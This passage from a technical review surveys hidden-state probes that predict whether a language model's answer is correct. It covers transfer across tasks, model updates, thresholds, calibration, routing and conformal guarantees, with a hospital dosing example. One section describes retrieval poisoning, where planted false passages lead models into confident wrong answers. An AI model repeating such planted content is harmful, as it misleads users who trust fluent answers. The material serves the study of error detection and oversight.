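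Gekhman and colleagues' Volvo B58 example, however, suggests that hidden states can sometimes show that a tempting association is wrong. The model preferred the answer "BMW", which looks like an associated error, but the probe still ranked "Volvo" above it. This may only be possible once the answer is part of the text, as it was for that probe. Testing such a probe on Cheang and colleagues' two kinds of error would help settle the question, but nobody seems to have done so.

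Much of the signal for unassociated errors is available without the model. Wikipedia page views alone separated Llama's unassociated errors from its correct answers with an AUROC of 0.87, compared with 0.93 for the probe. For associated errors, page views did no better than chance.

### From artificial falsehoods to the model's own answers

The choice of test statements also affects which errors a probe seems to catch. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?*, first repeated Azaria and Mitchell's experiment on true and false sentences and got nearly the same results. With Llama 2 7B, the classifier was 83% accurate on topics left out of training.

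But many of the false sentences were easy to reject, such as one claiming that zebras fly. Servedio and colleagues therefore built a harder set. For each true sentence, they tried every alternative value in the dataset and calculated the probability the model assigned to the result. They kept only facts the model seemed to have learned, then chose a false version that was about as probable as the true one, or more probable. Accuracy fell to 77%, or 74% when they trained the classifier on the original sentences. This fairly small loss shows that the classifier was not just detecting improbable text.

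Accuracy dropped more when the model wrote the statements itself. The researchers sampled ten answers to each trivia question, had GPT-4o mini grade them, and kept the questions where about half of the answers were right. They trained the classifier on questions from all but one of the collection's quiz websites and tested it on the remaining one. Average accuracy was 59% for Llama and 58% for OPT-6.7b, compared with about 50% for guessing, and tuning the cut-off didn't improve it.

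Every question in this test has both right and wrong answers from the model, so the classifier gains nothing by recognising hard questions, an ability that accounts for much of a typical probe's AUROC. This makes the test harder than ordinary use, but it is easier in another respect because it excludes every question the model always gets wrong. The 59% therefore measures how well the classifier judges answers to questions that the model gets right only some of the time, and it doesn't measure how well the classifier detects confident errors.

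### New subjects, formats and prompts

Probes transfer poorly between tasks that need different skills. The trivia direction, for example, failed on mathematical word problems. In *From Signals to Transfer*, Srey, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this depends on what the probe takes as input. They varied the input, the labels and the prompts one at a time. Earlier papers had often changed all three at once, so it was hard to tell which change had helped.

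They compared 19 inputs on seven datasets covering short factual, yes-no and multiple-choice questions. The table gives AUROC for linear probes on five of the inputs. The first column of results averages over five models, and the other two are for Qwen3 8B only.

| Input to the probe | Same dataset | New dataset, same format | New format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden states averaged over tokens and layers | 0.83 | 0.80 | 0.64 |
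| Last token, last layer | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 |
| Attention to the prompt relative to the answer | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.55 |
| Ten highest token probabilities | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Internal variance | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.75 |

On the dataset used for training, plain hidden states and attention were hard to beat. More complicated classifiers helped little there and generally made transfer worse. When the format changed, most of the lead disappeared, and the best input was internal variance, which consists of only three numbers. One is the entropy of the token probabilities. The other two measure how much the hidden state changes from layer to layer. The simpler of these is the circular variance:

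$$V = 1 - \left\lVert \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L} \frac{\bar h_l}{\lVert \bar h_l \rVert} \right\rVert$$

Here $\bar h_l$ is the average hidden state at layer $l$ over the tokens of the answer, and $L$ is the number of layers. If the vectors at all layers point the same way, $V$ is 0. If there are only two vectors and they are at right angles, $V$ is about 0.29.

A probe on three numbers has only three weights and a bias, so it can't learn much about the topics or format of its training questions, unlike a probe with thousands of weights. This plausibly explains the better transfer, but I would not treat the ranking of inputs as settled, because the transfer results come from single runs. On Gemma 3 12B, compressed inputs again transferred better as a group, but their order changed. Srey and colleagues also found that some single-number inputs ranked answers in opposite directions depending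 on the training dataset.

Changing the prompt can also weaken a probe. Srey and colleagues asked models for one sentence of reasoning before the answer on two multiple-choice datasets. The probes generally became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, even though the models' accuracy did not fall. Longer reasoning partly reversed the decline.

Probes trained on correctness labels from a judging model were consistently better than probes trained on labels from ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap. On one set of science questions, the ROUGE-L labels matched a person's on only 55% of answers, compared with 94% for the judging model's.

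Srey and colleagues then trained probes on all seven datasets together and applied them to long passages about people, books, cities and other subjects. A language model split the passages into single claims, and another graded the claims. For Qwen3 8B, the internal-variance probe had an average AUROC of 0.68 across eight sets of passages, compared with 0.58 for the last hidden state. For Llama 3.1 8B the figures were 0.66 and 0.55, and for Gemma 3 12B both were 0.59.

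So some signal carries over from short benchmark questions to open-ended text. But the entropy of the token probabilities, which needs no training, reached 0.68, 0.66 and 0.61 for the same three models, so a developer with no labels could start with it and lose little predictive performance. These scores are averages, and results varied widely by subject. Gemma's internal-variance probe reached 0.70 on inventions and 0.51 on books.

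Even a small change of subject can make a probe much worse at predicting correctness. A probe trained on 256 claims from biographies written by Qwen had an AUROC of 0.78 on similar biographies, but 0.65 on a second set written with nearly the same prompt. The two sets covered different people, and the judge that labelled the claims had reference texts only for the first set, so differences in the labels may explain part of the drop.

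### Misleading text in the prompt

Many deployed systems search a collection of documents and add what they find to the prompt. If a document is wrong, the model may repeat the error with high confidence.

*Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?* (Zhou, Medina and Chawla, 2026) gives an example with Qwen 2.5 7B. When asked who the president of the United States was, the model answered "Joe Biden". The first token's raw score, before conversion into a probability, was 30.6, and the next-best token scored 25.9. When the prompt stated that an invented "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, the model gave that name. The first token then scored 45.3 and the next-best 32.0.

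They measure uncertainty from the $K$ highest scores $a_k$:

$$EU = \frac{K}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}(a_k + 1)}$$

For the five listed tokens, the measure falls from 0.045 without the false statement to 0.033 with it. A weakness of the measure is that adding the same amount to every score would lower it without changing any probability. In this example, though, the gap between the top two tokens' scores also grew, from under 5 to over 13, so the model did become more certain.

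In a larger test, Zhou and colleagues took 3,000 questions with supporting passages and had a language model rewrite the passages to be plausible but wrong. Three models answered each question 15 times without a passage, 15 times with the correct passage and 15 times with the altered one. With altered passages, the models were often wrong in nearly all 15 answers. On questions where the altered passage turned mostly right answers into mostly wrong ones, uncertainty fell for Qwen and Gemma and did not rise for the third model. But the researchers calculated uncertainty from the most certain tokens in each answer, so it may have risen at other tokens.

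Repeated sampling does little to catch such errors, because the samples agree. It is unclear whether a correctness probe would catch them. Zhou and colleagues also trained probes, which usually did better than token probabilities, but those results appear to come from questions without added passages.

Liu and colleagues measured how much false passages reduce accuracy. Their six models answered 44% to 75% of trivia questions correctly without a passage, 82% to 91% with a correct passage, and 30% to 41% with a false one. Irrelevant passages also lowered accuracy, from 71% to 58% for Llama 3 8B.

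They then looked for an internal sign of whether a passage was correct, using two quantities from earlier work. The external context score (ECS) measures how closely the hidden states of the answer resemble those parts of the passage to which the model attends most. The parametric knowledge score (PKS) measures how much the feed-forward parts of each layer, which hold much of a model's stored knowledge, change its prediction of the next token. Liu and colleagues combine them as

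$$\Psi = \text{ECS} - \lambda\,\text{PKS}$$

where $\lambda$ puts the two on the same scale. A high value suggests that the answer comes from the passage more than from stored knowledge. Averaged over four models, $\Psi$ was higher with the correct passage than with the false one for 79% of questions. The models' stated confidence was higher with the correct passage for only about 20%.

Stated confidence is probably no worse than guessing, despite that 20%, because Liu and colleagues counted only cases where confidence was strictly higher. A model that gave a confidence of 100 both times counted as a failure. A more important limitation is that the test compares two versions of a passage for the same question, while a deployed system usually has one passage and has to decide whether to trust it. The study doesn't show that a single cut-off on $\Psi$ would work across questions.

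If a passage contradicts something the model learned in training, the hidden states may reflect the conflict, but the conflict doesn't show which side is right. For example, if a regulator has lowered a drug's maximum dose since the model was trained, the hospital's current guideline will conflict with the model's stored knowledge, while an outdated leaflet will match it. A detector that treats conflict as a warning would flag the guideline and accept the leaflet. For a new drug, the model has no stored dose, so a false leaflet would cause no conflict. In both cases, checking the document's source and date is a better defence than relying on an internal signal.

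### When the model changes

A probe's weights are fitted to the hidden states of one model. Further training of the model can change those states, and the probe may then fail even if they still encode whether an answer is correct.

*Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (2026) tested this with probes for safety and privacy. Fine-tuning made the old probes worse, but new probes trained on the updated model recovered most of the loss. Training aimed at privacy did the most damage to probes that detect private information. Quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits, did less harm than fine-tuning the quantized model. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) likewise found that probes deteriorated after a model was trained to refuse harmful requests, but not to a similar degree after quantization alone.

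Longer training can make a probe useless. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fell to nearly chance within 1,500 further training steps. The paper also describes a repair that needs no labels. It passes the same texts through the old and new versions of the model and fits a matrix $A$ and a vector $c$ that convert one set of hidden states into the other:

$$h_{\text{old}} \approx A\,h_{\text{new}} + c$$

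The old probe can then run on the converted hidden states. The conversion restored performance in all nine cases tested. *Relative Representations* instead describes each hidden state by its similarity to the hidden states of a set of reference texts. These similarities change less than the hidden state itself, and using them substantially reduced the loss.

Some model updates do less damage to probes. Du (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, found that the direction separating true from false statements was very similar before and after the training that turns a base model into an assistant, while the direction for refusals changed. But *Represented but misread* (2026) suggests that how well probes transfer depends on which token they read. In a test about a text's authorship, probes from the base model still worked at the tokens of the text, but less well at the position where the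 model forms its answer, which correctness probes often use.

Keeping the same cut-off after a model changes is a further risk. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) cites work by Das and Fioretto in which probes trained on Qwen 2.5 7B lost accuracy at most layers of its instruction-tuned version. In the paper's own test on the same pair of models, the false-positive rate at the old cut-off changed by less than a factor of two. That may be tolerable for some uses, but if software sends flagged answers to a pharmacist, false alarms could still take up almost twice as much of the pharmacist's time.

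Most of these studies tested probes for something other than correctness. Updating a model can change which questions it gets right, whereas it doesn't change whether a message contains a phone number. If the new version has learned children's doses, a probe trained on the old version may still flag its answers about them as likely errors. Converting the hidden states won't fix this, because the conversion preserves the old probe's judgements. Only newly graded answers can show that those judgements are out of date.

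### Checks before and during use

The most informative test before deployment is to leave a whole domain out of the probe's training data. A hospital could train its probe without any questions about children, then test it on such questions, measuring both the AUROC and the error rate among answers that score above the existing cut-off. It should repeat this for several domains, since Srey and colleagues' results varied so much between subjects.

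Probes need a separate score for confident errors. Blocking attention, as Cheang and colleagues did, is impractical for most developers, but they can sample ten answers to each test question and keep the questions on which all ten agree. Agreement can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within that group, so a probe's AUROC on the group shows what the probe adds to sampling. The group must contain enough errors to measure this, so developers may need to grade extra questions about well-known subjects.

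The developer should also rerun a fixed set of questions after every change to the model, the system prompt or the retrieval source. Someone has to grade the new answers each time, because they may differ from the old ones. If the system retrieves documents, the set should include questions with a correct passage, a false one and an irrelevant one.

Once the system is in use, someone should regularly grade a random sample of the answers it has accepted. User complaints are a poor substitute, because users have little reason to question a fluent, confident answer. The samples have to be fairly large. If 10 of 200 graded answers are wrong, the estimated error rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 9%. A hospital that grades 200 answers a month could therefore take several months to notice that its error rate rose from 5% to 7%. Running the fixed set after an update,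 by contrast, could reveal a large problem the same day.

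## Setting the threshold for answering, withholding or passing on a query

The nurse's software shows the dose if the score is above a threshold. Otherwise, it withholds the dose or sends the question to a pharmacist. A hospital can set the threshold based on how much harm a mistake could do, or choose one that keeps the error rate among displayed doses below a target.

### A threshold from the cost of a mistake

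Suppose a right answer gains 1 point, a wrong one loses $c$ points and withholding gains nothing. If an answer has probability $p$ of being right, showing it gains $p - (1-p)c$ on average. This is positive when

$$p > \frac{c}{1+c}$$

If a wrong dose does nine times as much harm as a right one does good, the threshold for answering is a 0.9 probability of being right. If a right dose scores 1 point and a wrong one scores −9, an answer with a 95% chance of being right gains 0.95 − 0.45 = 0.5 points on average, while one with an 80% chance loses 1 point on average.

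If the scoring penalizes a wrong answer as much as it rewards a right one, the threshold is 0.5. *Reading Between the Lines* (Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues, 2025) used this scoring to evaluate hidden-state probes for models that read text in images. But its example of a dangerous mistake is reading a speed limit of 50 mph as 60, which surely does more harm than a correct reading does good, so a car would need a higher threshold.

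Sending a question to the pharmacist usually gains more points than leaving it unanswered. If the check deducts $r$ points and always produces the right answer, it gains $1-r$, and the threshold for showing the model's answer rises to $1 - r/(1+c)$. With $c = 9$ and $r = 0.5$, the threshold is 0.95. The software should send more queries to the pharmacist when $r$ is smaller.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes using the same rule in tests of language models. The instructions would state a confidence target $t$. A wrong answer would lose $t/(1-t)$ points, or 9 points for a target of 0.9, and "I don't know" would score zero. A model would therefore do best by answering only when its chance of being right is above the target. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) describes a way to train models to follow such targets, after an earlier attempt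 had failed to produce different behaviour for different targets. With a probe, a developer can change the threshold without retraining the model.

### Turning a score into a probability

Setting the threshold by the relative harm of each kind of mistake works only if the scores are calibrated, meaning that each score matches the share of answers with that score that are correct. For example, about 90% of the answers scored 0.9 should be correct. Raw probe scores often aren't calibrated.

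Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, trained a linear probe on Gemma 2 2B, using the last layer's hidden state at the end of the answer. Nearly all their questions came from SQuAD and were given with a passage containing the answer. The probe ranked answers well, with an AUROC of 0.88, but its probabilities were too low, partly because the training procedure gave less weight to right answers. The expected calibration error was 0.22. This is the average gap between the mean score and the share of right answers, across groups of answers with similar scores.

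Platt scaling is a common correction. It takes the probe's weighted sum $s$, before the function that squeezes it into a probability, and fits two numbers $A$ and $B$ to graded answers:

$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(As+B)}}$$

The toy probe described earlier had a sum of 0.9 and therefore a score of 0.71. If $A$ is 1 and $B$ is 1.4, the corrected score is 0.91, just above the threshold for $c = 9$. The correction keeps the answers in the same order as long as $A$ is positive. In Alves and Vermeersch's test, Platt scaling cut the calibration error from 0.22 to 0.006 and left the AUROC unchanged.

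A score can have a low calibration error and still not be useful. Gemma got 81% of the questions right, so a score of 0.81 for every answer would be perfectly calibrated but couldn't distinguish correct answers from wrong ones. Gemma's stated confidence had a similar problem. Its calibration error was only 0.07, much lower than the uncorrected probe's, but its AUROC was 0.57, close to the 0.5 expected from chance.

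The Brier score, or average squared error, combines both properties:

$$\text{Brier} = \text{reliability error} - \text{resolution} + \bar y(1-\bar y)$$

The reliability error is a squared version of the calibration gap. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between groups of answers with different scores, and $\bar y$ is the overall share of right answers. For the uncorrected probe, the formula gives a Brier score of 0.07 − 0.064 + 0.154 = 0.16, no better than giving every answer the same score. Platt scaling removed almost all of the 0.07, which lowered the Brier score to 0.09. For stated confidence, the reliability error was only 0.006 before scaling, so the Brier score stayed at about 0.15.

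### A threshold from a target error rate

A hospital may find it hard to choose a value for $c$ and easier to require that at most 5% of the doses its software shows be wrong. The software then needs only a score that ranks answers well, not calibrated probabilities. The developer grades a held-out set of answers, sorts them by that score and chooses the loosest threshold that meets the target.

Every threshold gives a coverage and a selective risk. In the notation of *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), where $s(x)$ is the risk score of query $x$ and $\tau$ the threshold, these are

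$$\phi = P(s(x) \le \tau), \qquad R = P(\text{wrong} \mid s(x) \le \tau)$$

A risk-coverage curve plots $R$ against $\phi$. *HALT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) gives four points on such a curve for Qwen 2.5 7B on TriviaQA, using a small network that reads only the question's hidden states. The table converts the paper's accuracies into counts for 1,000 questions.

| Coverage | Accuracy when answering | Answered, right | Answered, wrong | Withheld, right | Withheld, wrong |
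|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 85.7% | 857 | 143 | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 91.6% | 733 | 67 | 124 | 76 |
| 60% | 95.6% | 574 | 26 | 283 | 117 |
| 40% | 97.7% | 391 | 9 | 466 | 134 |

At 60% coverage, the system meets a 5% error target. It avoids 117 errors but also withholds 283 right answers.

Whether answering fewer queries is worthwhile depends on $c$, the number of points lost for each wrong answer. If $c$ is 9, answering everything scores 857 − 9 × 143 = −430 points. The scores at 80%, 60% and 40% coverage are about 130, 340 and 310, so 60% is the best of the four. If $c$ is 1, answering everything is best, with 714 points.

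The two ways of choosing a threshold can give different results, because a target error rate applies to the average over all accepted answers, while the cost rule applies to each additional answer. Raising coverage from 60% to 80% adds 200 answers, about 80% of them right. With $c = 9$, those answers do more harm than good. But a hospital with a 10% error target would accept them, because the error rate across all accepted answers would still be 8.4%.

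Bhatnagar and colleagues' figures are more useful as an illustration than as a measurement. They give the model's accuracy on TriviaQA as 85.7%, but an appendix gives 56.7% for a larger set that includes training questions. They also report an area under the accuracy curve of 0.875, although the area estimated from the four points is about 0.95.

The model's overall error rate limits what any score can do. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, gives the smallest share of queries that a system must withhold to bring an overall error rate $\mu$ down to a target $\alpha$:

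$$\frac{\mu-\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

If the model gets 14.3% of the 1,000 questions wrong and the target error rate among the answers given is 5%, the system must withhold at least 98 answers (9.8%), even with a score that perfectly separates right answers from wrong ones. With such a score, all 98 would be wrong answers. If the model's accuracy were actually 56.7%, the minimum would be 40%.

Comparing methods at strict accuracy targets also shows differences that AUROC does not. Alves and Vermeersch measured the share of answers that a system could accept while meeting each of three accuracy targets. The text classifier in the table, which uses only the passage, question and answer, is the best of three methods at the 95% target.

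| Score | AUROC | 90% accuracy | 95% accuracy | 97% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on hidden states | 0.88 | 85.5% | 62.1% | 38.2% |
| Text classifier | 0.80 | 73.1% | 22.7% | 4.6% |
| Token probabilities | 0.80 | 71.8% | 15.4% | 8.4% |
| Stated confidence | 0.57 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The probe accepts modestly more answers than token probabilities do at the 90% target, and four times as many at 95%. Coverage at a strict target depends on how many errors are among the highest-scoring answers, whereas AUROC averages over the whole ranking. At the 95% target, 43% of the answers sent for review were wrong, compared with 19% of all answers, so reviewers would spend more of their time on errors.

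These results come from one small model and mostly from questions whose answers are in a supplied passage. On the 164 test questions without a passage, the probe's AUROC was only 0.62. Alves and Vermeersch also left out semantic entropy and other sampling methods, so the table doesn't show whether the probe would beat them.

### Passing risky queries to a stronger system

Bhatnagar and colleagues propose sending risky queries to a slower but more reliable system, such as a larger model or one that searches for documents. The default model starts writing while the probe scores the question. If the risk is low, the user gets the answer without added delay. If the risk is high, the query goes to the more reliable system in less time than it takes to generate one token. With a detector that has to read the finished answer, the user would have to wait for two complete answers whenever the risk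 was high.

They don't report how well this works. Where the draft from January 2026 should give the improvement in accuracy, it has the placeholder "xxx".

The improvement would depend on how accurately the stronger system answers the queries it receives. In the example with 60% coverage, the default model would have got 283 of the 400 risky questions right, or 71%. A stronger system that also got 71% right would cost more without improving accuracy. One that got 90% right would raise the total number of right answers from 857 to about 934.

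Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*, did measure the benefit of routing. They trained probes to predict, before any answer, whether each of five candidates would solve a mathematics problem. Three of the candidates were GPT-OSS-20B at different levels of reasoning effort. For each problem, the router chose the candidate with the highest value of

$$\hat p_i - \lambda\, \hat c_i$$

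where $\hat p_i$ is the predicted chance of success, $\hat c_i$ is the candidate's average cost on a scale from 0 to 1, and $\lambda$ is the weight given to cost. For example, take a small model with a predicted chance of 0.85 and a cost of 0.1, and a large one with 0.95 and 1. If $\lambda$ is 0.05, the router picks the large model, and if $\lambda$ is 0.2, it picks the small one.

On the MATH problems, the router matched the most expensive candidate's 92% accuracy at about 70% lower cost. On the 2025 AIME competition, it reached the same 93.3% accuracy for $1.15 instead of $1.75, but that test had only 30 problems. On GSM8K, a small mathematics model was as accurate as the most expensive candidate at a seventh of the cost. A developer could have found this by comparing the models' averages, without a probe.

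The probes became less reliable as GPT-OSS reasoned for longer. Between low and high effort, the model's accuracy rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, while the linear probe's AUROC fell from 0.78 to 0.64. This makes sense because the probe reads the hidden states at the end of the question, before the model has done its reasoning. The drop is a concern for current systems, many of which reason at length before they answer.

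A router that uses each candidate model's own hidden states has to run the question through every candidate. Milios and Pal (2026), in *Scout Before You Route*, avoided this by running the question through one small model, Qwen3 4B, without generating any text. Linear probes on Qwen3 4B's activations predicted each candidate's chance of success and the length of its answer. The router then weighed the value of a right answer against the predicted cost.

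Predicting length matters because reasoning models write far more for some problems than for others. On eight of nine datasets, the router that predicted length cost 9% to 33% less to use than one that assumed a typical length for each candidate, at the same accuracy. Both routers used the same success predictions, so the savings came from predicting length. Increasing the small model's size beyond about 2 billion parameters brought no further savings. As in Ashuach and colleagues' experiments, much of the information needed to predict a model's success was available without that model's own hidden states.

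### Whether the realised error rate matches the target

A threshold that keeps errors below 5% on one set of questions may not do so on another. Phillips and colleagues tested this with four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, on TriviaQA, BioASQ and MedicalQA, a set of medical exam questions. They split each set of 1,000 questions into 700 for training, 150 for choosing the threshold and 150 for testing.

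One experiment compared semantic entropy from ten samples with a correctness probe applied at the end of the question. It also combined the two scores with a logistic regression, because the probe often flagged wrong answers that had zero semantic entropy. Each table cell gives the AUROC for semantic entropy, the probe and the combination, in that order.

| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
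|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 / 0.813 / 0.863 | 0.737 / 0.669 / 0.702 | 0.688 / 0.642 / 0.666 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 / 0.888 / 0.910 | 0.717 / 0.709 / 0.722 | 0.648 / 0.671 / 0.681 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 / 0.752 / 0.785 | 0.777 / 0.746 / 0.761 | 0.701 / 0.755 / 0.789 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 / 0.750 / 0.796 | 0.811 / 0.759 / 0.791 | 0.772 / 0.569 / 0.628 |

The combination did better than the probe alone in all twelve cases, but better than semantic entropy alone in only five. Compared with semantic entropy, it did better on all three question sets for Qwen and worse on all three for Llama and Ministral. One likely reason it often did worse is that Phillips and colleagues trained it on the same questions as the probe. The probe would have looked more accurate on those questions than on new ones, so the regression probably gave it too much weight. Many of the differences are also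 within the uncertainty of a 150-question test.

When generating ten samples per query is impractical, a system can combine the correctness probe with a semantic-entropy probe, and the two together require only one pass. On trivia, this combination had an average AUROC of 0.824, almost the same as the 0.826 of full semantic entropy.

To measure how far the realised error rate is from the target, Phillips and colleagues define the target calibration error:

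$$\text{TCE} = \mathbb{E}_{\alpha}\big[\,|R_{\text{test}}(\alpha)-\alpha|\,\big]$$

For each target error rate $\alpha$ from 5% to 30%, they choose the threshold on the calibration questions and measure the error rate $R_{\text{test}}(\alpha)$ among accepted test questions. If the target is 10% and the measured rate is 18%, the gap is 0.08. The TCE is the average gap over all the targets. The next table shows the TCE averaged over the four models.

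| Questions | Semantic entropy | Correctness probe | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.084 | 0.061 | 0.053 |
| BioASQ | 0.109 | 0.215 | 0.156 |
| MedicalQA | 0.411 | 0.491 | 0.494 |

Even the smallest of these gaps is large for someone who wants a 5% error rate. On BioASQ, adding the probe to semantic entropy increased the average gap, mainly because Qwen's gap rose from 0.197 to 0.389.

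TCE has two weaknesses as a measure of safety. It penalizes an error rate below the target as much as one above it. Also, when no threshold meets a target, it uses the model's overall error rate, as if the system had answered every question. The models got only 17% to 23% of the MedicalQA questions right, so some of the large gaps there come from systems that correctly withheld every answer.

Ministral on BioASQ was the clearest failure at strict error targets. With scores based only on entropy or token probabilities, the error rate did not fall below 15% at any useful coverage, and the realised error rate stayed well above the targets. Adding the correctness probe brought the realised rate much closer to them.

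### How many graded answers a strict target needs

Some of these gaps were unavoidable with 150 calibration questions. If a threshold accepts 40 of them and two are wrong, the observed error rate is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be as high as 15%.

The calculation is simplest when none of the accepted answers is wrong. If the true error rate is $R$, the chance of seeing no errors in $n$ independent answers is $(1-R)^n$. For an error rate of 5% and 60 answers, this is 0.046. So if a developer grades 60 accepted answers and finds no errors, the rate is below about 5% with 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 1% with the same confidence takes about 300 answers without an error.

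With one error, the 5% target requires 93 accepted answers, and with two errors it requires 124. If the software accepts a fifth of all queries, the developer has to grade about 300 queries to get 60 accepted answers, and 1,500 to get 300.

Showing with confidence that the error rate is below a target takes many more graded questions when the true rate is close to that target. With the 4.4% error rate in the example from Bhatnagar and colleagues, it would take roughly 3,000 accepted answers, or 5,000 graded questions, to be confident that the rate is below 5%.

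Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, use the general version of this calculation, the Clopper–Pearson bound. For $k$ errors among $n$ accepted answers, the upper bound $U$ is the error rate at which $k$ or fewer errors would occur with probability $\delta$:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{k}\binom{n}{i}U^i(1-U)^{n-i}=\delta$$

The method chooses the loosest threshold for which $U$ is no higher than the target error rate. Qwen 2.5 7B had an overall error rate of 12.5% on trivia questions. With semantic entropy as the score and a 5% target, the method accepted 39% of the questions on average, with a realised error rate of 3.7%. With a 10% target, it accepted 83%, so lowering the target to 5% more than halved the share of questions accepted. For Vicuna 7B, an older model, the method found no threshold that met the 5% target in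 99 of 100 random splits of the data.

Trying many thresholds makes it more likely that one of them passes by luck. Dong and Shinnou's theorem corrects for this by dividing $\delta$ by the number of thresholds. With 20 thresholds, the number of error-free answers required rises from 60 to 117. They skip this correction in their experiments, arguing that the error rate changes fairly steadily with the threshold. Kotte's procedure is safer because it starts with the strictest threshold, loosens it step by step and stops at the first failure, so it doesn't need the correction. Dong and Shinnou's procedure continues after a failure, so the theorem doesn't strictly cover their results, although the realised error rates were mostly below the targets.

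### What conformal guarantees cover

Conformal methods use graded examples to give guarantees about future queries without assuming that the model or its score is good. They do assume that the graded examples and future queries are exchangeable, meaning every order of them is equally likely, as with random draws from the same pool.

The basic version produces a set of possible answers. Suppose a developer has 99 graded questions and records the risk score of the right answer to each. The score of the right answer to a new question is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking, so it has a 95% chance of being no higher than the 95th lowest of the 99 scores. The set of all answers that score at or below that value therefore contains the right answer 95% of the time.

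A nurse looking up a dose needs one answer, whereas conformal prediction typically returns a set. Conformal risk control extends conformal prediction to other kinds of error, but its standard theorem requires the error to change in only one direction as the threshold loosens. The error rate among accepted answers can rise or fall. If one of ten accepted answers is wrong, the rate is 10%. Accepting one more right answer lowers it to 9%, and then accepting a wrong one raises it to 17%. *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026) points out that the standard theorem therefore can't be applied directly.

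Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, analyse a method that keeps a running total as the threshold loosens. For a target error rate of 5%, each accepted right answer subtracts 0.05 from the total and each wrong one adds 0.95, so it takes 19 right answers to make up for one error. The method picks the loosest threshold at which the total is low enough. That point may come at the end of a lucky run of right answers, and Wang and colleagues construct a case in which the true error rate is above the target. Their own method starts from a threshold found to be safe on separate data and loosens it only enough to accept a limited number of further answers.

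The same kind of error occurred when Alves and Vermeersch chose a threshold for 97% accuracy with one of their text classifiers. Its accuracy on held-out answers was 94.2%, so it made almost twice as many errors as intended.

Methods differ in what their guarantees average over. Wang and colleagues' guarantee averages over possible calibration sets as well as future queries, so a particular hospital's threshold could still miss its target. Under Dong and Shinnou's theorem, a hospital can be 95% confident that its own threshold meets the target, but the target is still an average over all the queries the software accepts.

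For example, suppose 90% of the accepted queries are about adults and 2% of those answers are wrong, while 10% are about children and 30% of those are wrong. The overall error rate is 4.8%, which meets a 5% target, but a nurse asking about a child would still get a wrong dose almost a third of the time. The hospital could set a separate threshold for children, but it would need enough graded answers about children to do so.

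No finite number of groups turns this into a guarantee for a single query. Two questions can have the same score and belong to the same group even though the model knows the answer to only one of them. Calibrated probabilities have the same limit, since a score of 0.95 means that 95% of all answers with that score are right.

The guarantee also no longer holds when the queries change. Kotte found that a fixed threshold missed its target in 14 of 16 transfers between datasets. The guarantee also covers only errors that the grading method detects, which is a concern for Dong and Shinnou's trivia results because they graded answers by similarity to the reference answer.

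### Access, cost and what the user sees

A customer who can't access a model's hidden states can use a detector that works from token probabilities, if the provider returns them. One such detector, *HALT* (2026), uses a small network to process the 20 highest log-probabilities at each token. It is unrelated to Bhatnagar and colleagues' system of the same name. If the provider returns only text, the customer can train a text classifier or run the query through a small open model.

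Graded answers are likely to cost far more than computation, which is rarely the obstacle, especially if pharmacists have to do the grading. Alves and Vermeersch's probe has 2,305 parameters and took less than two minutes to fit. Producing and processing the answers to about 99,000 questions took six hours on one graphics processor. Bhatnagar and colleagues say that their detector needs less than a thousandth of the computation for one token. Judging by its size, that is true only of the smallest versions, since the largest has 37 million parameters, about half a percent of the model's. Even the largest needs negligible computation compared with writing an answer.

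The choice of which token to probe affects what the user experiences. A probe on the finished answer is usually more accurate than one on the question. In Bhatnagar and colleagues' test on trivia, including the answer's hidden states raised the AUROC for Qwen from 0.873 to 0.940. But the software then has to hold back the text until the answer is complete, or show it and possibly retract it. Stopping a long answer midway has the same problem.

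The software must also show something in place of a withheld answer. In the trivia example with 60% coverage, the model would have got 71% of the withheld questions right, so "I don't know" would often be misleading. A message that the answer needs checking, with a link to the pharmacist, would be more accurate. A percentage could mislead the nurse, who may take "95%" as a statement about this patient's dose when it is an average over many answers.

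All the results above come from benchmarks or simulated routing. There seems to be no public account of a live product that uses a correctness probe to decide which answers its users see. Companies with closed models could be doing this without announcing it, but there are no published error rates or coverage figures from such a system to compare with the benchmark results.
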